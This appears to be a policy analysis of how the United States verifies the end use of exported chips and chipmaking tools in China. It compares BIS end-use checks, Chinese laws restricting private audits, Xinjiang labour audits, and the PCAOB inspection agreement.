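| Who decides | Diverters refusing | Honest companies refusing | Chance that a refusing company is diverting |
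|---|---|---|---|
| Each company | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| The government blocks half of all visits at random and companies decide the rest | 95% | 65% | 14% |
| The government blocks every visit | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| The government mainly protects diverters | 60% | 5% | 57% |

BIS can therefore learn more from a selective refusal than from a general one. If the ministry approved most visits but repeatedly blocked those to a few fabs, BIS would have good reason to suspect these fabs. It would still have to rule out other explanations, such as secret military work that did not involve American goods.

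The threat of listing can also make a refusal more informative, provided that companies are free to choose. Honest companies that stand to lose American supplies have a strong reason to accept checks. If only 5% of them still refused, along with 90% of diverters, a refusal would raise the estimated chance of diversion to 67%. This does not work where the government decides, because an honest company then has no way to distinguish itself from a diverter.

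### Is it fair to punish the company?

The rule allows BIS to penalise companies that have done nothing wrong and cannot meet the condition for avoiding the penalty. BIS acknowledged that a company may be added to the Entity List because of circumstances outside its control.

The best defence of the policy is that an export licence is not a right. A seller can reasonably refuse to supply sensitive goods if it cannot find out what happens to them, even when the buyer is not to blame. This defence works well for the Unverified List, which mostly adds paperwork and removes licensing exemptions. Companies can also leave that list fairly quickly. BIS removed seven after about eight months.

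It works less well for the Entity List. If the government blocks every visit, the refusal is no evidence against any particular company, and moving a company to the harsher list mainly puts pressure on the government. This harms innocent companies, which is hard to justify unless the pressure gets inspectors in. The objection is weaker for a state-owned company such as Yangtze Memory, because the government that controls the visits also owns the company.

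BIS could make the policy fairer without giving up the threat of listing. It could tell each company whether its own conduct or its government's caused the listing. It could also reserve the Entity List for cases where the goods are especially dangerous, or where the pattern of refusals suggests the company itself is responsible.

### Why the threat failed in Russia

BIS made the same threat to Russian companies. According to Kurland, the agency moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List within a year of the new policy. The listings penalised the companies but did not give inspectors access.

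The difference is probably that Russia had little trade with the United States left to lose. After its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, BIS made it a policy to deny licences for a wide range of goods going there, so admitting American inspectors would have restored hardly any trade. China was still buying American chips and machines in 2022, and its companies could expect to buy more if the visits went ahead.

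Once the United States stops selling a product to China altogether, it can no longer offer that product in return for access for end-use checks. A total ban may still be the safer choice for the most dangerous goods, but BIS then has to find out by other means whether they are reaching China.

With Russia closed, BIS specialists concentrated on shipments that might be diverted through third countries to Russia or Belarus, according to the May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. A lack of staff seriously limited checks in those countries. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that exports by four American chipmakers to Armenia and Georgia had nearly doubled in a year. In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS made only five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia.

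The Senate report gives 1,304 checks concerning Russia for those two years, based on BIS figures, while the auditors' report gives 676. Different definitions may explain the gap, but it is still a reason for caution about Kurland's figure for China, which also came from BIS and has no published breakdown.

The May audit also casts doubt on whether BIS carries out its threats. Only eight of the 94 unverified checks led BIS to put the companies involved on the Unverified List. All eight were from fiscal year 2023, when 65 checks ended unverified. Specialists admitted that they should have nominated companies for the list in another 19 cases. In one of these, a company had ignored BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposedly based. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody did, and supervisors blamed staff turnover.

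BIS also failed to put 15 of the 94 on its internal watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked about them. A company that knew this might reasonably have ignored an inspector's request. The threat to list companies in China seems to have worked because BIS announced it publicly and had just listed 31. It will keep working only if BIS actually lists companies that block visits.

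BIS defended its checks by pointing out that almost 20% had ended without a favorable rating. But most of those were unverified cases, in which officers had not established a violation.

### The Affiliates Rule and China's rare earths

A company on the Entity List may be able to keep buying through a subsidiary that BIS has not listed. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the Affiliates Rule. Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains that the rule applies a listed company's licence requirements to any foreign business in which listed parties together own at least 50%. The rule would strengthen the 60-day threat, because a company whose government blocked a check could no longer avoid the licence requirements by buying through unlisted subsidiaries.

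As of December 2026, the rule is not in force. The United States suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the bureau has not repealed the rule and can bring it back without further notice.

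China obtained the suspension by offering to pause its own restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for strong magnets and many electronic parts. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China imposed controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded the controls in October. China then paused the expansion after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January, when the American suspension also ends.

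China has also suspended a separate set of restrictions on minerals bound for the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that this suspension now lasts until 27 January 2027. If talks fail, China could bring back both sets of restrictions within a few weeks.

None of this formally changes the 60-day rule, and BIS can still list a Chinese company whose government blocks a check. But listing companies has become riskier. If BIS moved dozens of large companies to the Entity List at once, China could respond by cutting off materials that American manufacturers need, such as rare earths. China had not yet used rare earths in this way when it yielded on inspections in 2022, so BIS may find it hard to repeat that year's success.

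BIS would probably find it easier to apply the rule to one company at a time, starting with cases where the refusal looks selective. A single listing puts less trade at risk and gives China less reason to retaliate on a large scale. BIS also doesn't need China's cooperation to fine American equipment suppliers that break the rules. The United States could also bargain for access, for example by reviving only part of the Affiliates Rule if the ministry agreed to a longer period for visits.

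## Private auditors under Chinese law

American officials inspect goods in China under an agreement between the two governments. A private export auditor would have only the buyer's permission, and would work under Chinese laws that have become much stricter about gathering information for foreign governments.

Suppose an auditor visits a data centre in Shanghai, counts the chips and tells BIS that some are missing, and the American supplier then stops selling to the owner. The Chinese authorities could find grounds to act over the visit, the report and the lost sales.

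### Collecting the evidence

On 7 April 2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, published Decree 834, which regulates the security of industrial and supply chains. Under Article 13, the authorities will act against anyone within China who investigates supply chains, or collects information about them, in violation of China's "laws, administrative regulations, or departmental rules". This translation comes from *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, a briefing by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun.

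Lawyers disagree about whether Article 13 creates a new ban. Zhong Lun calls it a "Ban on Unauthorized Audits" and sees it as a direct response to foreign requirements for labour and environmental audits. Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026) advises foreign companies to assume that any structured collection of data about a Chinese company's supply chain could attract scrutiny. But CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* argues that the article prohibits nothing new and only connects supply chain research to existing law on national security, data and espionage. Debevoise, in *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026), also thinks the article repeats existing prohibitions, but expects them to cover unapproved audits done to comply with American forced labour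 law.

The wording supports CMS's reading, because an investigation has to break some other rule before Article 13 applies. This gives an export auditor only limited protection, since many other rules could apply. Fangda Partners, another Chinese law firm, lists laws on state secrets, espionage, data exports, and surveying and mapping, as well as rules on investigations for foreign clients. It also includes "end-user and end-use verification", which is an export auditor's main job, among the activities that companies now need to reassess.

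The Chinese authorities did not need Article 13 of Decree 834 to shut down a private investigation. In March 2023, three years before the decree, they raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies and business partners for its clients, and detained five Chinese employees. The city's statistics bureau later imposed penalties of about $1.5 million on the firm for carrying out foreign-related investigations without approval. An export auditor with official approval would be safer, but the government would then decide which audits take place.

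### Sending the report to BIS

An audit is useless to BIS if the results cannot leave China. Fangda Partners, citing Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, advises companies not to give foreign authorities original supply chain data or core technical data without Chinese approval. Beijing could therefore admit the auditors, let them count every chip and then block their reports. BIS would have to treat a missing report as a failed audit.

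Decree 835, published on 13 April 2026, gives China another way to stop the report. It targets "unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction". Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) defines this as foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests or the rights of its citizens and organisations. The Ministry of Justice leads the decision on whether a measure qualifies, which depends partly on whether the foreign state has a sufficient connection to the conduct it wants to regulate. After a decision that a measure qualifies, nobody may carry it out or help to do so.

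The penalties could apply to both the audit firm and its staff. According to Reed Smith, the government can put foreign firms and individuals that take part on a new Malicious Entity List, then freeze their assets in China, fine them or deport them. Chinese companies can also sue for compensation. If BIS's audit requirement fell under the decree, a data centre that lost its chip supply after a bad audit might sue the auditor.

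The decree lets Chinese citizens and organisations ask the ministry for permission to comply with a foreign measure, so a data centre that wanted more American chips could apply to admit an auditor. Debevoise reads the wording as barring foreign applicants unless they apply through a Chinese subsidiary, so a visiting auditor would probably need its client to apply. No application is publicly known, so it is unclear how readily the ministry would agree.

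According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the ministry had used the decree twice by late August 2026. Both cases concerned European Union investigations into foreign subsidies, one of the security equipment maker Nuctech and the other of the online retailer JD.com. In the JD.com case, the ministry objected to demands for extensive information about operations inside China, without specifying which demands went too far. It did not dispute the EU's right to investigate. The objection is an uncomfortable precedent for export audits, which also depend on information from inside China. But the ministry had not yet put anyone on the Malicious Entity List or issued a prohibition order, the decree's tool for stopping a named person or company from complying.

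### Stopping sales after a failed audit

Article 15 of Decree 834 applies to foreign companies that interrupt normal trade with Chinese parties, discriminate against them or otherwise threaten substantial harm to China's supply chains. The government can investigate such a company, restrict its trade and investment, and forbid Chinese parties to deal with it. Morgan Lewis points out that the authorities do not have to prove intent to harm China. CMS adds that the measures can extend to organisations the company controls or participates in, with no minimum ownership share.

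A chipmaker that stopped deliveries after a failed audit could therefore face a Chinese investigation for obeying its American licence. The article does not define "normal market transaction principles", and CMS considers it unclear whether obeying a foreign government's order would violate them. Suppliers could reduce the risk by writing the audit condition into every contract in every country before the first delivery. The condition would then be harder to call discriminatory, but suppliers could still be accused of causing substantial harm.

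Even an audit firm with no other business in China would have employees at risk. Article 16 requires people in China to carry out the government's countermeasures, and Debevoise warns that the authorities can stop individuals who violate them from leaving the country.

### What China has enforced so far

China's Ministry of Commerce issued its first blocking order on 2 May 2026. The United States had sanctioned five Chinese oil refiners for allegedly taking part in transactions involving Iranian oil. The order forbids Chinese citizens and organisations to recognise, enforce or comply with those sanctions.

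The order came a few weeks after the two decrees, but it rests on older laws and on blocking rules from 2021. Fangda Partners says the blocking rules cover foreign measures that restrict Chinese companies' trade with third countries. They would not clearly cover an audit attached to a direct sale from the United States, though they might cover one attached to chips resold from another country. Decree 835 is not limited to measures that affect trade with third countries.

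The order may still affect chip exports. Fisher-Owens, an export control lawyer, told Kharon, an American company that sells data on sanctions risks, that exporters could until recently require a Chinese distributor to name its customers. He expected this to become harder now that the blocking rules were so prominent, but said some distributors would still cooperate to please their suppliers. This is one lawyer's forecast, and nobody has published figures on refusals.

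The measures of 5 August concerned auditing much more directly. The ministry banned people and organisations in China from dealing with six American bodies, including Verité and the Responsible Business Alliance, which work on labour audits, and Altana, which maps supply chains. Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* notes that the order freezes no assets, bars nobody from entering China and describes no specific audit or test by any of the six. The stated reason was that the six had assisted American sanctions related to Xinjiang, a region in north-west China. Five days earlier, the United States had added 43 Chinese companies to its forced labour list.

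On the same day, China also listed an American compliance testing company. It suspended follow-up factory inspections that Chinese certification bodies had entrusted to American ones, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). China had earlier blacklisted a foreign firm that analyses Chinese chips.

The August order relied on the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, so it does not settle the argument about Article 13. But it shows that China will punish private firms whose evidence supports American restrictions, and an export auditor would produce such evidence for BIS.

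### Beijing's case against foreign end-use rules

Chinese officials have objected mostly to sanctions, but their argument applies to end-use rules too. In Xinhua's *China opposes U.S. suppression of Chinese firms over so-called "forced labor prevention"* (2026), a Commerce Ministry spokesperson objects that the United States imposes unilateral sanctions on Chinese companies under its domestic laws, and calls this "typical economic coercion". According to Reed Smith, China holds that such sanctions need United Nations authorisation or another basis in international law.

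Applied to chips, the argument would be that a server in Shanghai belongs to its Chinese owner and is subject to Chinese law, so Washington exercises authority in another country if it decides who may use the server and sends someone to check. Hiring a private firm does not fully answer this objection, because BIS would accredit the firm, approve its plan and receive its findings. Chinese state media already describe supply chain tracers in these terms. Global Times' *A GT investigation examines the funding, government ties and questionable business practices* calls three of the listed bodies "hired guns".

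The American reply is that the buyer accepted the conditions when it bought the chips. Debevoise notes that Decree 835 opens by asserting China's own right to regulate conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China. Both governments therefore accept that some rules can apply across borders, but they disagree about what connection is enough. Beijing's argument is strong against an inspection on its territory without its permission, but much weaker against a seller that declines to sell more.

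### Why labour auditors left Xinjiang

Companies that buy from Xinjiang have already tried using private auditors where the government did not want certain findings. Researchers and foreign governments accuse China of forcing Uyghurs and other minorities there to work, partly through state programmes that transfer them to factories. China's Commerce Ministry maintains that there is no forced labour in the country, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. blacklisting of Chinese firms* (2026).

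Clothing and electronics brands often check their suppliers through social audits, in which a private firm inspects the factory, reads its records and interviews workers. *Crisis of Confidence* (Coca, 2022) reports that in 2020 four large audit firms said they had stopped this work in Xinjiang. Observers attributed the decision to heavy policing and a lack of access to factories. One of the four was Bureau Veritas, which Aarne and Grunewald mention as a possible export auditor.

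Auditors outside Xinjiang were also at risk. In 2021 the Chinese authorities raided and closed the Shenzhen affiliate of Verité, which China blacklisted five years later, and interrogated eight local employees for hours. They gave no reason, but many observers suspected a link to its recent research on Uyghur forced labour.

Social audits had serious weaknesses even without this pressure. Renaud Anjoran, a supply chain consultant who has worked in China since 2005, told Coca that companies commonly had an official factory for auditors to visit while half or more of the manufacturing took place elsewhere. Chip auditors would have to watch for the same trick at a fab. Surprise visits can help. Kate Larsen, another consultant, made an unannounced audit in Guangdong, about 2,000 miles from Xinjiang, and found around 100 Uyghurs in a workforce of 5,000. She believes they had come through the transfer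 programmes.

### The Volkswagen factory audit

After reputable firms leave, a company that needs an audit has to choose from the firms still willing to do one. Volkswagen had this problem at a factory it ran with the Chinese carmaker SAIC in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang. In June 2023 it promised an independent audit. That December it announced that the audit had found no sign of human rights violations, but it published only a one-page statement.

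The audit had some substance. A German consultancy accompanied a Shenzhen law firm. The consultancy's founder said they had checked three years of contracts and salary payments for all 197 employees, held 40 interviews and inspected the factory freely.

An advocacy group later received a leaked copy of the full report. China Brief's *An Assessment of the Audit of Volkswagen's Controversial Factory in Xinjiang* found problems that the public statement had not revealed:

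- The auditors sent live video of the interviews to the law firm's head office, which could have let the state watch, and they did not keep the workers anonymous.
- They did not ask general staff about forced labour.
- The law firm had no visible record of social audits and no accreditation for the labour standard it claimed to apply. It also had ties to the Communist Party.
- An expert who had helped develop the standard said that it was not designed to detect forced labour imposed by a state.

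China Brief is a critical source and got its copy of the report from an anonymous sender, but it says that nobody it contacted disputed the document's authenticity. Its criticisms show that the audit could not have ruled out forced labour at the factory, because a coerced worker would have had good reason to stay silent. They do not prove that the factory used forced labour.

Chips are easier to audit than labour conditions because an auditor can read a serial number or test a processor without relying on a frightened employee. A location check could therefore work even where a labour interview would not. The advantage is smaller when the auditor needs to find out what the chips are used for, because that depends on staff who may be just as afraid to answer honestly as the workers in Urumqi.

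### How the forced labour Act reversed the burden of proof

The United States responded with the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, which took effect in June 2022. It presumes that goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a special list, are the product of forced labour, so customs officers can keep them out without inspecting the factory.

An importer has two ways to get the goods released. It can show that the Act does not apply because the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or it can accept that the Act applies, prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour, and answer all of customs' questions. The list reached 187 entities in August 2026, and the United States announced three additions in October.

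HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* reports that by July 2026 customs had refused entry to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion. Covington's *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape* (2026) puts the value of all detained shipments at nearly $4 billion. Customs had therefore refused about a quarter of the detained goods by value, and had released the rest or not yet made a final decision.

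From October 2024 to April 2026, customs detained 17,651 shipments and refused 10,959 of them (62%), according to Holland & Knight. Their total value was only about $295 million, a small part of the nearly $4 billion since 2022. Importers may have moved away from risky suppliers, or customs may have concentrated on cheaper goods, but the totals do not show which explanation is right.

Release rates are harder to determine. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) found that the customs agency, CBP, stopped about 7,325 shipments in fiscal year 2025 and released about 6.5% of them. Those releases include both cases where importers rebutted the presumption and cases where they showed that it did not apply. The shipment count is also well below what Holland & Knight's figures suggest, probably because CBP began counting each import transaction separately in 2026.

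The presumption does not remove the need for evidence from China, and China's August order makes that evidence harder to obtain. Importers used several of the blacklisted bodies to show where their goods came from. Mondaq warns that Chinese suppliers may now refuse to work with these bodies, and perhaps with other auditors too. It also warns that a supplier's refusal is no defence at American customs. Chinese exporters could therefore lose sales if their customers cannot prove origin another way.

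Laboratories can do some of this work outside China. Two of the blacklisted companies tested 822 cotton products from shops and websites and found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19% of them. Such tests give no information about wages or working conditions, as Global Times objects, but under the Act, a link to Xinjiang is enough to trigger the presumption.

### Why the presumption is weaker for chips

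The forced labour Act works because customs holds the goods. If the importer provides no evidence, a container of shirts stays out of the American market, and the importer bears the loss. If a data centre refuses an audit, BIS can presume that it has diverted its chips. But the chips have already been exported, and the presumption does not bring them back or switch them off, so BIS can only block the next shipment.

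The size of each delivery therefore matters. Suppose a Chinese company orders 10,000 chips. If the supplier sends them all at once and the company then refuses an audit, all 10,000 go unchecked. If the supplier sends five lots of 2,000, and an auditor must verify all earlier lots before the next one leaves, a refusal after the first lot leaves only 2,000 unchecked.

Smaller lots only partly solve the problem, because a buyer could cooperate until the last lot arrives and then refuse inspections. BIS would then need something else to withhold, such as spare parts, repairs or the next generation of chips. It has more leverage over buyers of chipmaking machines, because the machines need regular maintenance.

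An American importer can usually look for another supplier if a Chinese factory will not cooperate, but a Chinese data centre is bound by its government's decision. If Beijing forbade all audits, the presumption would punish honest buyers too, as the 60-day rule can, and American chipmakers would lose revenue from those buyers.

A presumption is easier to use against data centres outside China whose operators do not answer questions, since the host governments may not object to an audit. In China, it works best when the company needs something from the United States year after year, as Chinese companies listed on American stock exchanges did when American inspectors asked to see their auditors' files.

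## The dispute over inspecting Chinese accounting firms

Companies whose shares trade in the United States have to publish accounts audited by an accounting firm. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), inspects those firms. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's past audits and read the work papers, which record what the firm checked and found, to judge whether it did the job properly. They don't audit the companies again. BIS would have to supervise export auditors in much the same way.

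The PCAOB inspects firms in more than 50 jurisdictions, but for over a decade China kept it out of firms in the mainland and Hong Kong. China's legal grounds, according to the trade magazine The Accountant, were that companies had to keep records of business done in China inside the country, and that laws on state secrets and national security limited what foreigners could see. An accounting firm in Shanghai could therefore break Chinese law by giving inspectors the files that American rules required it to provide. Chinese companies kept raising money in New York because, for most of that time, the United States imposed no serious penalty for the refusal.

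### The countdown to a trading ban

Congress created a penalty with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which Walsh, Eldridge and Son (2025), in *Market Trends 2024 25 Disclosure on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*, date to 18 December 2020. In its original form, the Act worked in three steps:

1. The PCAOB determines whether a foreign government is preventing it from inspecting accounting firms "completely".
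2. The SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms.
3. If this happens three years in a row, the SEC bans trading in those companies' shares on American markets.

The PCAOB made its first determination against China in December 2021. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* reports that the determination covered 35 firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, and that the SEC then identified more than 170 companies using them. These companies also had to disclose in their annual reports the Chinese government's control and influence over them. The SEC's *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* later put the number of companies facing a trading ban at roughly 200, with a total market value of $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Since the count started with 2021, trading could have stopped in 2024.

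Congress cut the three years to two in a spending law that the president signed on 29 December 2022. China had already let the inspectors in, so the shorter deadline cannot explain why it did. But the change makes shutting them out again riskier, because companies would have one year less to find another auditor or stock exchange.

### The agreement of August 2022

The PCAOB did not wait for an agreement before testing China's position. In March 2022 it opened investigations into two mainland firms and one in Hong Kong, and in April the China Securities Regulatory Commission began helping it obtain documents. On 26 August the PCAOB signed a Statement of Protocol with the commission and China's Ministry of Finance. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) on the agreement sets out three terms:

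- The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and suspected violations it will examine, without consulting the Chinese authorities.
- Inspectors see complete work papers with nothing removed, and can keep the information they need.
- Inspectors can interview, and take testimony from, anyone who worked on the audits.

These terms are much stronger than those American export control officers work under in China, where the Ministry of Commerce must approve each visit. They make it harder for the host to steer inspectors towards a clean file or to put forward only well-rehearsed staff.

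The Chinese authorities still transferred the documents to the PCAOB, and the securities commission arranged for witnesses to appear. A government that knows who is about to testify can pressure those witnesses, and none of the three terms prevents this.

Beijing could also keep particularly sensitive files out of future inspections by having companies leave American exchanges, because the PCAOB has no right to inspect the later audits of a company that no longer trades in the United States. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

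### The first inspections

More than 30 PCAOB staff worked in Hong Kong for nine weeks from September to November 2022. According to the PCAOB's second *FACT SHEET* (2022), published that December, they inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong. They deliberately chose kinds of audit that China had previously refused to open to inspection, including audits of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries.

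The inspectors began with five audits. They then added two more, one at each firm, in which the firm had done part of the work for another accounting firm. They added an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day. The firms had little time to prepare the files for the added audits, which made the test harder to stage. To check that they could take evidence away, the inspectors asked for one batch of documents halfway through and another at the end, and received both on time. They finished taking testimony on 11 November.

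On 15 December the PCAOB concluded that China had not obstructed it and withdrew the 2021 determination, which reset the countdown, as Orrick's *PCAOB Secures Complete Inspection Access to Audits of Chinese Companies* (2022) explains. The evidence comes almost entirely from the PCAOB, which had an interest in announcing a success, and it covers only two of the 63 firms. But the inspectors had picked difficult cases, so the small sample is more persuasive than a random one of the same size. In a statement reproduced by CCH, the SEC's chair was still careful to say that China had complied "at least in 2022".

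Somebody could have removed papers before the inspectors arrived. That is risky for an accounting firm, because an audit conclusion with no papers to support it counts against the firm. But if a data centre loses its shipping records, an export auditor may only be left unsure.

The inspectors reported many potential deficiencies, which the PCAOB considered typical of a first inspection in any country. The final reports followed in May 2023. In all four KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, the inspectors concluded that the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Such a finding does not mean that the companies' accounts were wrong.

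In November 2023 the PCAOB fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a total of $7 million after staff shared answers to internal training tests, and the following March it penalised three partners at KPMG's Chinese firm. Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025) reports that Centurion ZD, a Hong Kong firm that had worked on audits of the Chinese coffee chain Luckin, and its only partner agreed to pay $75,000, and that the firm permanently lost its registration. Losing registration, a penalty the PCAOB can impose from Washington, bars a firm from auditing companies listed in the United States.

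### Access in 2025 and 2026

Inspections were still producing reports at the end of 2025. The PCAOB published one dated November on the mainland Chinese firm of Forvis Mazars, and two dated December, on the mainland firm Da Hua and on BDO in Hong Kong.

American officials nevertheless doubted how good the access was. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would examine whether there was "robust access by competent auditors" to Chinese companies listed in the United States. *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) describes the review as a response to suspicions that China might be gaming the agreement. Neither that article nor Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026) identifies a blocked inspection or a withheld file.

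In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China and watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai. He also met the head of the securities commission and a deputy finance minister. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that he was the first PCAOB head to observe inspections on the mainland, and that the American side insisted it had not lowered its standards there. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents the trip as an effort to keep the 2022 agreement going.

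Access has therefore held for four years, at least formally. The PCAOB can issue a new determination whenever China obstructs it, and the PCAOB's *All News & Events Updates* from May to early October 2026 include none. A chairman's visit is weak evidence of how good the access is, because both governments plan it in advance. The Shanghai inspections are better evidence, because in 2022 the PCAOB did its fieldwork in Hong Kong.

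The PCAOB's own commitment may be less secure. Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 37 enforcement actions worldwide in 2025, down 27% from 2024 and the fewest since 2021. Some members of Congress had proposed abolishing the PCAOB. Enforcement seems to depend heavily on who is in charge. According to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, 76% of all the fines the PCAOB has imposed in auditing cases over 23 years came during the three and a half years under its previous chair, Erica Williams. If the PCAOB loses staff or interest in inspections, China can comply fully with the agreement and still face little scrutiny.

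### Changing auditors to avoid the ban

The trading ban applied to companies that used an accounting firm the PCAOB could not inspect. A Chinese company could therefore avoid the ban by hiring a firm elsewhere that the PCAOB could inspect, even if Beijing did not change its position.

*Do Chinese Firms Respond to U.S. Regulation with Compliance Shopping?*, by Donley, Jiang and Reichelt, examines how Chinese companies changed auditors from 2007 to 2022. Over the whole period, companies switched both from foreign auditors to local ones and the other way, and switches to local auditors were generally associated with better financial reporting. From 2018 to 2022, as the threat of delisting grew, companies shifted towards foreign auditors that the PCAOB could inspect. The researchers found some evidence that reporting quality fell at the same time.

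So the rule may have made some audits easier to inspect but worse. Their quality may have fallen because a foreign firm knows less about Chinese business and has fewer staff who can question a client's managers in their own language. But the study is largely descriptive, and companies that changed auditors under threat of delisting may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also ends in the year China began allowing inspections, so it cannot show whether companies went back to local firms afterwards.

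Export audits could fail in the same way. If BIS accredited only foreign firms because China could not easily intimidate them, a fab's auditor might be allowed to inspect everything but be unable to understand the production records. BIS would need to test auditors' knowledge of the equipment as well as their independence.

Changing auditors also weakens the pressure on the host government, because a company that finds its own way out has less reason to complain to Beijing. Chip buyers can escape similarly by renting computing power abroad or buying from smugglers.

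### Why the threat worked

China refused for more than ten years, then signed an agreement 20 months after Congress passed the Act and about eight months after the first determination. The timing strongly suggests that the threat mattered. To see when the same approach might work elsewhere, it helps to write down the host's choice in a simple form. Admitting inspectors is the better option for the host if

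*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the other side carries out its threat, *L* is what the host would lose if it did, and *C* is the cost of letting inspectors in, including any secrets they learn and any penalties that follow.

Suppose that *L* is 100 and *C* is 40. If the host thinks the threat is 90% likely to be carried out, its expected loss from refusing is 90, which is more than *C*, so it should allow the inspection. If it thinks the chance is only 9%, its expected loss is 9, so it should refuse. That 9% is close to the rate at which BIS listed companies after unverified checks related to Russia and Belarus.

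The Act made *p* high because officials had little choice about the penalty. The PCAOB still had to judge whether its access was complete, so China could hope for a lenient verdict. But after enough findings that it was not, the law required the ban, and only Congress could have changed that. BIS's 60-day rule, by contrast, only starts a review, and the government can suspend export rules as part of a trade deal, as it did with the Affiliates Rule.

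Congress could do the same for chips and fabs. A law could, for example, stop all new licences to export a category of goods to any country that had blocked export audits for two years. Officials would then find it much harder to drop the penalty in exchange for rare earths, but they would also be unable to spare an honest buyer or lift the penalty when it was doing more harm than good.

### What China stood to lose

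A high *p* achieves nothing if the host doesn't mind the penalty. Beijing did mind in 2022, because the ban threatened some of China's best-known companies, including the online retailer Alibaba. The Standard's *US audit inspection of Chinese companies in Hong Kong ends* reported that Chinese markets soared on the day of the news that the inspectors had finished, though hopes that China would relax its Covid rules also contributed.

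With AI chips, Beijing may prefer self-sufficiency to foreign supply. It wants Chinese companies to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and demand for the chips the United States has licensed for China has been weak. A ban on further sales could help this policy by removing foreign competition. In the example above, if *L* falls from 100 to 30 while *C* stays at 40, China should refuse inspection even when the ban is certain.

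Chinese AI companies may want American chips more than their government does, but the government decides whether to let inspectors in, and it has different things to lose by doing so. Beijing has its own reasons to want honest accounts, since fraud at a listed company hurts Chinese investors and makes it harder for other Chinese companies to raise money. But it may benefit when chips are diverted to companies or military bodies that it wants to supply, so catching diversion may not serve China's interests in the way that catching bad accountants partly does.

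Fabs that make older types of chip still depend on foreign machines, spare parts and repairs, so the threat of losing them could be serious. But a fab that the United States has already cut off has much less to gain from an inspection.

Access to Chinese accounting firms has not led to access to technology companies in general. *The Uninvited Inspectors* (王, 2026), an item on a Chinese state news site, relays a report that a US congressional commission visited three Chinese cities that summer but could not get meetings with some leading technology companies. The commission had urged Washington to tighten export controls, and it had no power to penalize companies that refused to meet.

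### What the threat cost the United States

A threat is also more believable when carrying it out would do little harm to the country making it. Banning trade in Chinese shares would have taken some business from American stock exchanges and left American investors with shares they could no longer trade at home. But the original countdown gave those investors up to three years to prepare, and the United States did not depend on Chinese listings.

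Cutting off chips and machines immediately costs American suppliers sales and encourages their customers to find permanent replacements. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths or penalising companies that obey American export controls. The US government warned American companies about such penalties in December 2026, according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, an Associated Press report. China's Commerce Ministry called the warning a smear and said companies obeying Chinese law had no reason to worry.

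*p* falls if Beijing expects these costs to stop the United States from acting. This holds even if the law makes the penalty automatic, because Congress can amend the law.

### Files can travel but fabs cannot

Holding the first inspections in Hong Kong made the concession easier for Beijing. The PCAOB could examine a mainland firm's audits without sending inspectors there, and the Chinese authorities could keep track of which documents left the mainland. Four years later the inspectors were working in Shanghai, so starting outside the mainland may have helped both sides get used to the work.

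An export auditor could copy part of this. A data centre could send its inventory and usage logs to Hong Kong, and a fab could send production and maintenance records. But the PCAOB's job is to judge the audit, and the work papers are the main evidence of how the firm carried it out. An export auditor needs to know whether the chips are physically there, and reading an inventory in Hong Kong can't confirm that the servers it lists are in Shanghai.

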